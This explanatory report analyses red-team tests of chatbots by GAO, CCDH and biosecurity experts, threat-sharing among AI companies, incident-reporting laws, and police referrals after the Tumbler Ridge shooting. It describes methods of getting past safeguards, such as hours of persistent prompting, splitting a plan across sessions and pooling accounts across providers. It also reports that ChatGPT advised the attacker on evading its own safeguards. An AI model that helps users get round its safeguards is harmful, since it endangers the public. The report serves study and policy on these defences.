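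To prevent misuse, GAO withheld its prompts and the technical instructions that the platforms gave. It also replaced the platforms' names with letters, so readers cannot tell which one produced which plan. Naming them would have shown would-be bombers which chatbot to try first. Because of this secrecy, outside researchers cannot repeat the test, and no company has to answer in public for a particular failure. GAO did share its findings with the companies on request.

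### What one success per platform proves

One success shows that a determined person can get a plan from a platform, but it is poor evidence of how often that would happen. If only 5% of attempts on a platform produced a plan, the first attempt would still have a 5% chance of success, so a single success cannot rule out a rate that low by the usual statistical standard.

The four results together are more informative. If all four platforms had the same success rate, the chance of four successes in a row would be that rate multiplied by itself four times:

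chance of four successes = rate⁴

If attempts succeeded 47% of the time, the chance of four successes in four tests would be about 5%, so the result suggests that the true success rate is above 47%. This assumes that the tests were independent, but the investigators may have used what they learned on one platform against the next. Each attempt also involved hours of persistence, so the rate does not measure how often a chatbot answers a single harmful question. Walsh said the four tests were not a statistically significant sample.

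One company reviewed more than 300 of GAO's prompts and gave GAO a more flattering count. It found that the model refused about a third, gave benign answers to a third and steered the user towards something less harmful in a third. Walsh gave this as an example of a company almost showing off its safeguards.

The three thirds are rounded, so they leave room for a few harmful answers. If 15 of 300 answers were harmful, the other 285 could still divide into three groups of 95, each nearly a third of the total. An attacker may need only those 15. Some of the benign answers may also have helped, because a plan consists mostly of ordinary facts, and a reviewer who sorts prompts one at a time will count each request for such facts as harmless. The Yemen weapons team had exploited the same weakness by dividing its work between sessions.

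GAO bases its claim about uplift on speed. On the summary page for *Artificial Intelligence*, it acknowledges that the information was not new, but says the platforms turned it into viable plans "within hours, rather than weeks or months". Nobody in the test tried to write the same plans with an ordinary search engine, so "weeks or months" is an estimate. The chatbots would have been at least twice as fast if a person with a search engine had needed 24 hours, and at least 13 times as fast if that person had needed four 40-hour weeks. Even small uplift trials, such as Anthropic's planning exercise for Claude Opus 4, included an internet-only group to provide this comparison.

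It is also unclear how much the time saved matters. The Palm Springs bomber and the teenager in Finland both reportedly began preparing months ahead, and someone that patient might have managed without a faster tool. But shorter preparation gives relatives and police less time to notice something wrong, and it may keep an impulsive person from giving up.

GAO's results are weak evidence about biological weapons, because companies guard that subject much more heavily. The tests also came before Claude Fable 5, and probably before the explosives classifiers that Anthropic described in September as recently launched. The results are better evidence about subjects that companies protected less in early 2026, such as explosives, which can also kill many people.

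### How the companies and the Senate responded

All four companies said their products had improved since the test. OpenAI told ABC that GAO had used an older version of ChatGPT, and Google said the same of Gemini. SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, said it works to improve safety with each release.

The reply is fair, but a company can make it about almost any outside test. GAO ran these tests in spring, finished its report in October and released it in November, by which time every company had newer models. A company could show whether the findings still apply by rerunning GAO's prompts on its current model and publishing how many still work. SecureBio has already made a similar comparison of successive OpenAI models in biology.

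Anthropic did not dispute that a determined tester can get harmful content from an AI system. GAO quotes a June statement in which the company said that every safeguard the industry uses is vulnerable to jailbreaks. Anthropic told GAO that it uses several layers of safeguards because it assumes any one of them can fail. This is a sensible design, but the investigators got their plans despite all the layers they met. Anthropic also said it could not verify the findings.

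Anthropic also objected to the comparison between the models, FedScoop reports. It has good grounds, because GAO tried one task on two platforms and a different task on the other two, with a single attempt on each platform. A difference between two platforms could therefore come from the task, the investigator's luck or the model. Random assignment would even out such differences over many tests, but not over four. GAO limited the harm by withholding the platforms' names, which prevents anyone from using the results to rank the companies.

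Hassan, who is due to become chair of the Senate Homeland Security Committee in January, said one of the first hearings would be about AI risks. She called a major attack planned with AI "a question of when — not if" unless Congress acts, and said a terrorist could log on and have a concrete playbook in less than 12 hours. However, GAO notes that the time could vary with the topic and the user's experience, and the users in its test were professional investigators. GAO made no recommendations.

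### Chatbots and violent teenagers

The ten-chatbot study by CNN and the campaign group CCDH tested a different weakness, which was how chatbots respond to a young user who shows signs of planning violence. The Star's *Study says AI chatbots help plot attacks* (2026) reports that the testers posed as 13-year-old boys in the United States and Ireland in November and December 2025. They used the default free versions and worked through 18 scenarios. According to SOFX, they first asked questions that suggested mental distress, then asked where to attack and what weapons to use. ASIS International says they also planted other clues, such as racist remarks.

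Eight chatbots helped in more than half of their responses. Meta AI helped in 97%, DeepSeek in 96% and, according to Harici, ChatGPT in 61%. Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds* names Snapchat's My AI and Claude as the two that refused most of the time.

These percentages are less precise than they look. They are consistent with 72 responses per chatbot, the number that 18 scenarios, two boys and two requests would produce. If CCDH counted this way, Meta AI helped only one more time than DeepSeek, and ChatGPT's 61% has a margin of error of plus or minus about 11 points. The gap between the best and worst chatbots is still far too large to be due to chance.

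Reports also give two different figures for Claude. According to one, it discouraged the user in 76% of responses. According to another, it deflected or discouraged the user in 33 of 36 conversations, or 92%. Both could be correct, because the second figure counts whole conversations rather than individual responses and also includes deflection, which can mean turning down a request without trying to talk the user out of violence.

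CCDH set a much lower bar for help than GAO did, since a school's location or advice on choosing a rifle could count. CCDH's study therefore measures whether chatbots will help more than how much their help would add to an attacker's abilities. Whether they help still matters when the user appears to be a distressed child, because people would expect a friend or teacher who heard the same questions to respond to the child's distress as well as the questions.

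Claude did best in CCDH's test, yet it was one of the four platforms that gave GAO an attack plan. A model may be good at recognising an openly troubled teenager and still fail against an adult who spends hours trying to get round its safeguards. A high refusal rate in CCDH's test is therefore no evidence that a platform would withstand GAO's.

A chatbot that declined every question about schools or guns would also get a perfect score from CCDH. SecureBio's biology tests avoid this problem by including harmless requests.

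### What biosecurity experts found

In 2026 the New York Times reported on biosecurity experts who had questioned chatbots about biological weapons. The experts were better placed than the testers at GAO and CCDH to recognise a dangerous answer, because they could tell when a model had given information not found in textbooks and when an impressive answer was wrong.

The experts' knowledge also makes their results harder to apply to novices. An expert knows which follow-up questions to ask and which suggestions to ignore. A beginner who asked the same opening question might never reach the passage that alarmed the expert, or might not recognise its importance. The transcripts are better evidence about users like the scientists in Anthropic's five biology cases.

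The transcripts do not provide a failure rate either. Ten alarming conversations picked out by experts could come from 20 attempts, a rate of 50%, or from 2,000, a rate of 0.5%. Ten may still be enough to cause concern if one of them contains something new. But readers can't judge whether it's new without seeing the dangerous part, which a responsible newspaper has to leave out.

Google replied that the transcripts came from earlier versions of Gemini, that newer versions filter out the more serious requests, and that much of the information was already public. Alexandra Sanderford of Anthropic said that plausible-sounding text is different from what a person would need to act. OpenAI pointed to its work with outside experts. Sanderford is right, and the same distinction applies when a company cites a model's exam scores. The laboratory trial with novices remains the best attempt to measure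 the difference.

According to Inc., the Times noted that a biological catastrophe is unlikely, though a potent weapon could kill millions. The same article says Indian authorities arrested a doctor in 2025 who was accused of planning to attack crowded areas with a plant toxin. Officials reportedly recovered evidence from the doctor's ChatGPT history. In January 2026 the British broadcaster LBC found that another chatbot, Grok, could be prompted to give instructions for making the same toxin. Neither finding shows that ChatGPT gave the doctor useful help, and a doctor already has more scientific training than the novices the safeguards are mainly meant to stop.

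### Comparing the three tests

| | GAO | CCDH and CNN | New York Times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testers | Government investigators posing as ordinary users | Researchers posing as 13-year-old boys | Biosecurity experts |
| Subject | A bombing or an attack on the grid | 18 scenarios of violence, including shootings, stabbings and bombings | Biological weapons |
| What counted as help | A plan that a person could probably carry out | Advice on where to attack or what weapon to use | Answers that worried the experts |
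| What it can establish | A persistent user can get past the safeguards | How often chatbots help a user who shows warning signs | Models can produce material that specialists consider dangerous |

A company could improve on one of these three measures and get worse on another, though news reports often treat such findings as measurements of the same danger. Training a model to spot distress would raise its score with CCDH but might do nothing against GAO's investigators. A stricter biology classifier could satisfy the Times' experts without changing the other two results.

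None of the three provides an estimate of how much more an attacker could do with a chatbot than without one. GAO could get closer to an estimate by giving half its investigators a search engine and the other half a chatbot, then having experts grade the plans without knowing which tool was used. It could also repeat each test. Twenty successes in twenty attempts would suggest a success rate above 86% for that platform, and would take up to 240 hours, or about six weeks of one person's time. A government agency could spare that time, and the repeated tests would allow a fair comparison if every platform faced the same task.

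### Did anyone notice the investigators?

GAO's test could also have shown whether company staff notice a person planning an attack. Companies know about the testers in their bug bounties, so staff may expect their dangerous requests. GAO's investigators gave no warning, so the companies had good reason to treat them as real users.

It is not publicly known whether staff at any of the four companies investigated the accounts or alerted anyone. GAO counts suspended accounts together with refusals and deleted information, so its results table does not show how many platforms suspended an account. Even a suspension would not show that staff had investigated, because an automated system can close an account before anyone reads the conversation.

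About 100 of the 300 prompts were refused, and any of those refusals could have led a reviewer to the account. A reviewer who opened it would have seen a user who kept returning to the same attack after each refusal.

Two of the plans included an exact date and time. If a reviewer had seen one and believed it, the company would have had to decide whether the danger was imminent and credible enough to call the police. If GAO tells the companies which accounts it used, they can check their records for the test period and say whether anyone considered calling the police.

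## Sharing threat information between companies and governments

A user banned by one company can still use other companies' chatbots. Some users spread their work across companies before anyone bans them. Google Threat Intelligence Group found a hacking group linked to China using a relay that pooled Gemini, Claude and OpenAI accounts, so each company could see only part of what the group was doing.

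A refusal can also send a user elsewhere. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a person linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert influence campaign against Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but the same person later had it edit status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without its help. In hacking, attackers may lose little by moving to a weaker model. *Testimony of Sandra Joyce* (2026), given to a US House subcommittee on Google's behalf, describes attackers using less sophisticated models to find software flaws by building specialised software around the models.

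A calculation with invented numbers gives a rough idea of how much a warning could help. Suppose a user tries five companies in turn, moving on after each ban, and each company has a 60% chance of catching the user before they get the help they want. The chance that all five catch the user is 0.6⁵, or about 8%, so the user succeeds 92% of the time. Now suppose that the first company, if it catches the user, warns the other four, and that the warning raises each one's chance of catching the user to 95%. The user would then succeed about 51% of the time (0.4 + 0.6 × (1 − 0.95⁴)).

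Forty of those 51 points come from the first company failing to detect the user, which sharing cannot fix. A warning also cannot stop someone from downloading an open-weight model.

### The Frontier Model Forum agreement

The main arrangement for passing warnings between AI companies is a voluntary agreement that the members of the Frontier Model Forum signed in March 2025. The Forum is an industry-supported nonprofit with six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, is not a member, and neither are the Chinese companies that release leading open-weight models.

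The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists three kinds of information that members may share:

- weaknesses in a model or its safeguards, such as jailbreaks
- threats, meaning attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or to manipulate it, including who may be responsible and what technical traces they leave
- capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with CBRN weapons or advanced hacking

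The platform behind the chikungunya request fits the second category because its developers evaded Anthropic's regional blocks. Someone who openly asks for help with a poison and gives up when the model refuses is harder to categorize, because that person has not broken into anything or exposed a weakness, and the third category concerns what models can do rather than who uses them. Judging by the public summary, the companies wrote the agreement mainly to deal with attacks on their models, and it covers dangerous customers only when they also attack a model. The full text may be broader, but it is not public. A commenter in *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem* notes that outsiders therefore cannot tell whether or how the Forum enforces the agreement.

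Even before the agreement, the Forum helped companies alert researchers at other firms, for instance when Anthropic published several jailbreaks. Today, a member that finds a new jailbreak can send it confidentially through the Forum's system to the teams working on the problem at other companies. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses for this information, all limited to safety and security, such as companies testing their own models and improving their safeguards. A company may train its model to resist the jailbreak but may not use a rival's report of a new capability to improve a product. In its public accounts, the Forum gives no deadline for sending a warning and does not say whether a recipient has to act on it.

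In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported that members had exchanged collections of jailbreaks, improved safety procedures and information about security flaws. Members had also used the Forum's information-sharing agreement to develop guidance and test questions for dual-use requests in biology and hacking. The Forum did not say how many warnings members had sent, or give an example of one company catching a user because another had warned it.

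The most specific use reported so far is to stop rivals from copying models. According to the article *Frontier Model Forum*, which cites Bloomberg, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google began sharing methods in April 2026 for detecting Chinese developers who train on their models' answers. All three lose money if a rival copies their work, so they have a strong reason to cooperate. Warning a competitor about a would-be poisoner brings no such financial benefit, and may mean admitting that a safeguard failed.

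Companies also contact one another directly. Anthropic found a Chinese studio running more than 20 dating apps on which thousands of AI personas posed as people, and it sent details to the other AI companies whose models the studio used. It also shared information with other companies when weapons developers worked across several platforms, and after the takedown of reseller networks in May 2026. Anthropic does not say whether any of these warnings went through the Forum.

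### What companies publish and what they hold back

AI companies share some threat information publicly through threat reports. OpenAI has published such reports since 2024, and Google released at least four in 2026, the latest from Google Threat Intelligence Group on 16 November.

Anthropic's September 2026 report stands out because it includes biological cases. The seven case studies in OpenAI's February report cover scams, influence campaigns and an apparent attempt to cultivate American officials and policy analysts. Google's May report covers hacking and influence campaigns. Mitchell (2026) writes in *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops* that Google's September report covered spies, criminals and influence operators.

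Each company chooses which cases to publish, and Google's reports come from a team that specialises in hacking, so the difference does not show that Claude attracts more dangerous biologists than ChatGPT or Gemini. The Wall Street Journal, not an OpenAI threat report, revealed that hundreds of ChatGPT users had asked about biological weapons and poisons.

The companies also have different evidence. OpenAI relied heavily on what scammers typed into ChatGPT, and says it could not verify the scammers' claims about how much they stole. Google can also use evidence from Mandiant, its security consultancy, which investigates hacks of other organisations, so it can find AI-assisted attacks that did not involve its own model.

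Technical indicators, such as attackers' web domains and server addresses, are the most useful information a company can publish about hacking. Anthropic left them out of its 2025 espionage report but included them for several hacking operations in its September 2026 report. Google also classifies attackers' methods using MITRE's public catalogues, which let defenders compare groups of attackers.

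Biology has no real equivalent to the indicators that let a hospital block a malicious server, since a hospital cannot find someone else's bird flu experiment by searching its own network. Private sharing matters more in biology because the people who could act on a warning are mostly other AI companies, DNA suppliers, research funders and governments. Anthropic published no indicators for its five biology cases and withheld the research techniques as well as the names.

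Publishing more would also help attackers. Others can learn to use a jailbreak from a detailed account of it, and operators who read how investigators found their operation learn what to change. The Forum says some of the material its members develop is too sensitive to release publicly. Sharing within a private network carries the same risk to a lesser degree, because each new recipient of a collection of working jailbreaks could leak it.

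### Legal and commercial limits on sharing

Competition law exists partly to stop rivals from coordinating, and a warning system requires some coordination. Telling a competitor about a jailbreak is unlikely to cause much legal trouble. US antitrust agencies said in 2014 that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information should not raise antitrust concerns. The six members would take a greater risk if they all agreed to refuse the same customer, which could look like a boycott, or if they told one another what their unreleased models can do.

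In *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), the Forum's executive director asked for clear guidance on what companies may share under antitrust and export-control law. Giving a foreign national certain technical information can legally count as an export, even inside the United States. Meserole also wanted to know when the public could obtain information that companies had volunteered to an agency. A company is less likely to tell the government about a failed safeguard if a journalist or competitor can later request the document.

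Privacy law matters most when a warning identifies someone. In the European Union an email address counts as personal data, so a company needs a legal basis for giving it to a rival. US law restricts what communications providers may voluntarily disclose from customers' messages, with an exception for emergencies that endanger life, but how far those rules apply to chatbots is unsettled. Companies can avoid some of these problems by describing a reseller's servers or a type of jailbreak instead of handing over conversations. This works less well against a lone attacker, whose identity may be the only useful thing to share.

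Besides the law, companies have good reason to be cautious about sharing users' names, because most people whom classifiers flag are innocent. A mistaken warning could shut a virologist out of six companies' products instead of one. A company that receives a name should therefore treat it as a reason to review the account, not as proof that the person is dangerous.

### Who in government receives a warning

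The United States has no single office for warnings about AI misuse. Meserole told Congress that many developers have voluntary channels to the government, including to CAISI, the Commerce Department body that tests advanced models. CAISI may be able to judge whether a model's answer is dangerous, but it has no power to search a laboratory or arrest anyone. CISA and the FBI deal with cyberattacks, and the National Nuclear Security Administration has the expertise to assess nuclear questions.

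In the United Kingdom, the AI Security Institute has a similar testing role and also depends on companies' cooperation. The National Cyber Security Centre handles serious cyberattacks, while the police handle threats from individuals.

Anthropic reports that it told government authorities about the chikungunya platform and about a user linked to Iran who had used public information to compile guides for targeting US naval forces. It names no agency in either case and does not say what the authorities did. For the other four biology cases, Anthropic describes bans and improvements to its safeguards but no specific warning to a government. It may have given one, since it says it shares intelligence "where appropriate", but readers cannot tell whether any health or security agency knows about the bird flu research.

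### What the law requires companies to report

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the largest models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

The definition of an incident matters more than the deadline, because only one of the four kinds covers ordinary misuse. That kind is harm from a "catastrophic risk" that has come about, meaning a risk that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a CBRN weapon, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped control. The other three kinds concern stolen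 or altered model weights, loss of control over a model, and a model that deceives its developer.

SB 53 therefore does not require a company to report a request for weapons help, whether blocked or successful, unless an attack follows and does enough harm. Conventional explosives are not on the list, so a company whose chatbot helped someone build a bomb that killed 60 people would apparently have no duty to report it. The hacking provision is also narrow. It probably would not have covered the espionage campaign of September 2025, however much damage it did, because people approved each stage.

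New York's legislature first passed the RAISE Act with a broader definition of a reportable incident. It covered unauthorised use of a model, or a critical failure of its controls, if the event gave demonstrable evidence of a greater risk of critical harm. Anthropic's eleven months without biology classifiers on its contractor platforms might have qualified. The state then amended the act to follow California's approach closely, so it now covers much the same narrow set of events. From 1 January 2027, large developers will have to report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it has occurred, a shorter deadline than California's.

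The European Union sets a lower threshold for harm. Its AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to report "serious incidents", including those that lead indirectly to a person's death or serious harm to their health. The EU's voluntary code of practice gives companies a way to meet this duty. Its reporting deadlines are two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for serious harm to health, property or the environment.

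| Event | California, and New York from 2027 | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| A classifier blocks a request for weapons help | No report | No report |
| A user gets weapons help but harms nobody | No report | No report |
| A chatbot helps a bomber who kills one person | No report | Probably, if the help contributed to the death |
| Expert-level help from a model contributes to a chemical attack that kills 60 people | Report | Report |
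| Hackers direct a model in an attack that causes serious, irreversible damage to a power grid | Probably no report, because people supervised the model | Report |

None of the biology or missile cases that Anthropic published in September 2026 would clearly have required a report under any of these laws, because nobody is known to have suffered harm. Governments would learn of some disasters through these laws after they happened, but they still rely on companies to volunteer warnings that might prevent one.

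### Proposals for a shared reporting centre

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center, led by the Department of Homeland Security. Industries such as banking and energy already have such centres, where companies exchange warnings about cyberattacks. The new one would share information about AI security threats among operators of critical infrastructure. That could help a water utility facing AI-assisted hackers, but the proposal does not obviously provide for warnings about individuals, such as a virologist suspected of planning an attack. In Britain, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank, urged the government in 2024 to set up a system for reporting AI incidents.

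Meserole argued that strengthening the channels companies already trust would be faster and more effective than building entirely new ones. The Frontier Model Forum also opposes broad reporting duties. It argues that vague definitions would bury serious cases under trivial ones, that short deadlines would produce unreliable reports, and that companies would share less with one another if doing so could trigger a duty to report to a regulator. It adds that an agency able to receive reports may still lack the staff to act on them.

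The member companies that support the Forum would have to file the reports, so they benefit if lawmakers accept these arguments. The point about volume is still sound. If a law required a report for every conversation that a first-stage classifier flagged, an agency could receive thousands of false alarms for each real attempt. The objection to deadlines is weaker, at least against SB 53, which requires little more than the date, a short description and the reason the incident qualifies. California also exempts these reports from public-records requests, which addresses part of Meserole's concern about disclosure.

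Relying on existing channels also has a drawback, because the Forum's agreement covers only six companies. In May 2026, the Forum still only planned to try sharing with other frontier developers and was still exploring how to share with governments. A developer outside the group may never learn that a new user was recently banned by another company.

Aviation, which the Forum cites as a field to learn from, has a way to collect warnings before anyone gets hurt. American pilots can report near misses confidentially to a system run by NASA, separately from the regulator, and those who report promptly can often avoid a penalty for an unintentional violation. A similar system for AI could accept reports of failed safeguards and of investigations that ended in a ban, after human review so that raw classifier flags did not overwhelm it. It would suit a case like the eleven-month gap in Anthropic's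 classifiers, because other developers could check their own systems for the same mistake. It would work less well for a suspected weapons programme, because investigators would need the names that a confidential safety system normally removes.

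## Tumbler Ridge and the reporting of users to police

AI companies mostly decide for themselves when to tell police about a user. They came under far more pressure over those decisions after February 2026, when an 18-year-old killed eight people in a shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, Canada. OpenAI had banned her from ChatGPT months earlier but had not told the police. The attack did not involve CBRN weapons, but a company faces the same decision about any user who may kill people, whether the user writes about guns, explosives or a toxin.

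### From the flag to the shooting

In June 2025 OpenAI's automated system flagged a ChatGPT account for conversations about gun violence. Human reviewers examined the account to decide whether the user had broken the company's rules and whether to tell the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not tell the police. The company's vice-president of global policy later wrote in a letter to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, that OpenAI had not found "credible and imminent planning", which was its threshold for doing so at the time (O’Leary, 2026).

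People now suing OpenAI claim that two of the reviewers saw a credible threat of serious physical harm and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities (McIntyre, 2026, *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*). O'Leary's letter mentions the human review but no disagreement. If the claim is right, the screening system worked, because it picked one account out of hundreds of millions and put it in front of people who recognised the danger. The failure would then have been in the final decision about whether to contact the authorities.

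On 10 February 2026 the user killed her mother and brother at home, then five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, and then herself, according to *OpenAI faces 30 new lawsuits from witnesses to mass shooting* (Chiang, 2026). About 25 other people were injured, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026).

After the attacker's name became public, OpenAI discovered that she had used a second ChatGPT account. The company's system for catching people who open new accounts after a ban for violence had missed it. OpenAI then reported the second account to the police. The operators behind the chikungunya request had also returned soon after a ban, but they used resellers and false identities.

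### From planning to risk

O'Leary told Solomon that OpenAI had changed its threshold "several months ago", with advice from experts in mental health, behaviour and law enforcement. The threshold used to be credible and imminent planning, but it is now an imminent and credible risk of violence, which a user can meet without ever mentioning "the target, means, and timing" of an attack. Mental health and behavioural experts now help to assess difficult cases. She wrote that OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account under these criteria if it discovered the account today.

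The old test would have missed many real attackers if reviewers expected all three details. As a hypothetical example, if an attacker had a 50% chance of mentioning each detail to a chatbot, independently of the others, only one attacker in eight would mention all three.

Both tests include the word "imminent", which is hard to reconcile with O'Leary's statement about the account. The shooting came more than seven months after the ban, so the June conversations can hardly have shown an attack about to happen. If OpenAI would refer the same account now, its reviewers must be reading "imminent" quite loosely. A loose reading suits weapons cases because an attacker may prepare for months, as the Palm Springs bomber reportedly did. A company that waited for signs of an imminent attack might not see any until the device was ready.

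O'Leary wrote her letter 16 days after the shooting, so "several months ago" probably means that OpenAI had adopted the new criteria before the attack. If so, it could have rechecked the accounts it had already banned for violence. By her account, the shooter's account would have met the new criteria. O'Leary does not mention such a recheck in the letter. Global News' *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter would be flagged to police today* reports that OpenAI did not answer when asked exactly when the change took effect.

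British Columbia's premier, David Eby, said the shooting could have been prevented, which is possible, but nobody can know. Police would have had seven months to visit the family and find out whether there were guns in the home, which OpenAI could not do. But they might also have met a teenager who had committed no crime and said the chats were fiction. Giansante notes in *The Tumbler Ridge Shooting and Canada’s AI Accountability Gap* that investigators were also looking into mental health support and the attacker's access to weapons.

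### The lawsuits in California

By November 2026, OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, faced 41 lawsuits over the shooting. Victims' families filed seven, and 30 more followed at the start of September from plaintiffs including school staff and students. Eby blamed OpenAI for the September suits, saying it had walked away from mediation, which he called inexcusable and disgraceful (The Canadian Press, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*, 2026). Later that month, British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, announced the province's own suit (Mall, *B.C. is filing lawsuit against OpenAI in California*, 2026). The local school district is also suing.

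OpenAI first tried to move the cases to Canada. According to *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (Weichel, 2026), the company argued that British Columbia's courts were best placed to judge the questions the cases raised about local policing, mental health treatment, gun regulation and schools. The individual plaintiffs replied that nearly everyone who had reviewed the account worked in California. They also said that British Columbia's wrongful death rules could allow some families to recover little more than funeral costs.

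In November OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss all 41 cases, saying it had no duty to warn anyone. Mark Stacey, whose wife died at the school, had argued that it did. He relied on a California case that requires psychotherapists to protect people their patients threaten, and said ChatGPT had played a similar role for some users, including the attacker. OpenAI's lawyers answered that neither the company nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist.

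That answer is correct, but a court could still extend the reasoning behind the therapist's duty to a company that reads a threat. Even then, Stacey would have a second difficulty, because California limits a therapist's liability to serious threats against a victim who can reasonably be identified. If the attacker never named the school or anyone in it, a therapist who had heard the same words might not have been liable either.

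OpenAI also argues that the First Amendment protects conversations with a chatbot as it protects books and video games. This is a better defence of what ChatGPT wrote than of what OpenAI's staff did after reading the chats. The plaintiffs mainly complain that the company stayed silent, and calling the police would not have restricted anyone's speech the way banning a book does.

OpenAI tried to keep thousands of the attacker's chat messages sealed but lost in early December, according to Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT logs secret*, which also cites a *Mother Jones* report that ChatGPT had advised the attacker on getting round its own safeguards. The records could settle several disputes. Wilkins (2026), in *Anthropic Reports User to the Police*, writes that the attacker relied heavily on ChatGPT to plan the shooting, a claim that goes well beyond O'Leary's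 letter. Outsiders who read the June 2025 messages could also judge whether OpenAI misapplied its old threshold or the threshold itself was wrong.

### What the figure of 200 referrals leaves out

OpenAI announced on 30 October that it had made more than 200 referrals in the third quarter of 2026, or about two a day. O'Leary put ChatGPT's users in the hundreds of millions. If there were 500 million, OpenAI referred about one in every 2.5 million.

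Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, lists much of what OpenAI did not disclose. The company published no figure for any earlier quarter, so outsiders cannot tell whether the new threshold led to more referrals. It did not say which countries or agencies received the referrals, how many concerned threats to particular people rather than wider plots, or how many led to arrests. It also did not say how many, if any, involved explosives, poisons or CBRN weapons.

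The most important missing number is how many of the referrals were unfounded. OpenAI says the referrals are "making a positive difference in disrupting violent plots". If ten of the 200 stopped a killing, most people would call the programme a success, but police would still have investigated 190 people who were not going to kill anyone. The public cannot tell whether the true split is close to that. It also cannot tell from a count of referrals how many users OpenAI reviewed, decided not to report, and later found to have hurt someone, as happened in Tumbler Ridge.

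OpenAI supported its claim with links to two news stories. One is about a cyberstalking case in Florida. The other is about a 36-year-old farmer in Brazil, whom police accuse of using ChatGPT over two months to discuss killing his eight-year-old son and attacking police officers. Neither is a typical mass-casualty plot. In the Brazilian case, OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's justice ministry. The authorities held the man for 54 days and released him on 13 August with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son. He was therefore arrested around 20 June, so OpenAI must have made this referral before the quarter it was reporting on.

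The man's lawyer denies that he is guilty and says OpenAI gave investigators only what he typed, without ChatGPT's replies. If so, police could not see whether the chatbot had treated his messages as a story, tried to calm him or encouraged him. A company that refers a user to the police should send both sides of the conversation, because someone's life may depend on how the police interpret it.

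Referrals are separate from the authorities' requests for data. Police made 28 emergency requests in the first half of 2026, according to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page. In the second half of 2025 they made ten, and OpenAI disclosed data in response to only one. At the third-quarter rate, OpenAI would make about 14 referrals for every emergency request it received in the first half of 2026.

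OpenAI has promised to publish a Community Safety Report every six months. The first is due in early 2027 and will cover July to December 2026. OpenAI says the report will explain how it detects and responds to violence, with anonymised examples and "relevant data", but it has not committed to any particular figures. The report could still be useful if it gave the outcome of each referral to police, where police disclose it, and separated weapons cases from the rest.

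*ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) describes new limits on ChatGPT that OpenAI announced at the same time. ChatGPT will give everyone less detail about past mass attacks, and it will be able to end a chat if the user seems fixated on violence. OpenAI may pause an account after several chats end this way. Since July, it has also alerted parents with linked accounts if it shuts their teenager's account over violence. The rules for under-18s would not have covered the Tumbler Ridge attacker at the time of the shooting, because she was 18.

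### An arrest in Florida

Anthropic has faced the opposite question, whether it reported someone who was only venting. On 26 September 2026 a woman in Florida allegedly wrote to Claude that she would "shoot up" the Lee County Sheriff's Office, and the next day that she had a new gun. Anthropic's monitoring system flagged the messages and its human reviewers reported them to law enforcement, according to *‘You are never truly anonymous’* (Constantin, 2026). Deputies arrested her at home without incident, and by 30 September she faced a felony charge. The sheriff said she had told investigators that she used AI like a "diary".

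The offence carries up to 15 years in prison, according to Dellinger's *Florida Woman Arrested Following Conversation With Claude That Allegedly Included ‘Threats’* (2026). The court set her arraignment for 2 November. This was at least the third such conversation to reach police since August, according to Downing's *Anthropic reports Florida woman’s Claude ‘diary’ threat to shoot up sheriff’s office* (2026).

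Her messages would probably have met even OpenAI's old threshold. They named a target and a weapon, and Dellinger's quotation includes the words "right the [expletive] now". OpenAI judged that the Tumbler Ridge account did not meet that threshold, and its user went on to kill eight people. An angry person may write threats that someone with a real plan would keep to herself. Two cases cannot establish how well explicit threats predict violence, but they are a reason not to rely on explicitness alone.

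Anthropic's decision was still reasonable. The woman had stated a target and claimed to have just bought a gun, and the reviewers could not check whether she meant it. The felony charge is more doubtful, because police can visit someone, assess the danger and look for a weapon without prosecuting.

The Florida law punishes the threat itself, so a conviction would not show that she had been dangerous. It covers written threats of a mass shooting that the writer sends or posts in a way that lets another person see them. Her lawyers could argue that nobody else reads a diary. Prosecutors could reply that Anthropic's staff did read hers, and that the company had warned her in its policies that they might. The US Supreme Court held in 2023 that prosecutors in a threats case must prove at least that the speaker consciously disregarded a substantial risk that others would see the words as threatening.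 Someone who honestly believed that nobody else would read the words has an obvious defence.

### What US law permits

US federal law allows a company to warn police in an emergency but does not require it to. The Stored Communications Act generally bars companies that carry or store the public's messages from handing the contents to others. Under an emergency exception, a provider may disclose messages relating to the emergency to a governmental entity if it believes in good faith that a danger of death or serious physical injury requires disclosure "without delay" (GPO, 2010).

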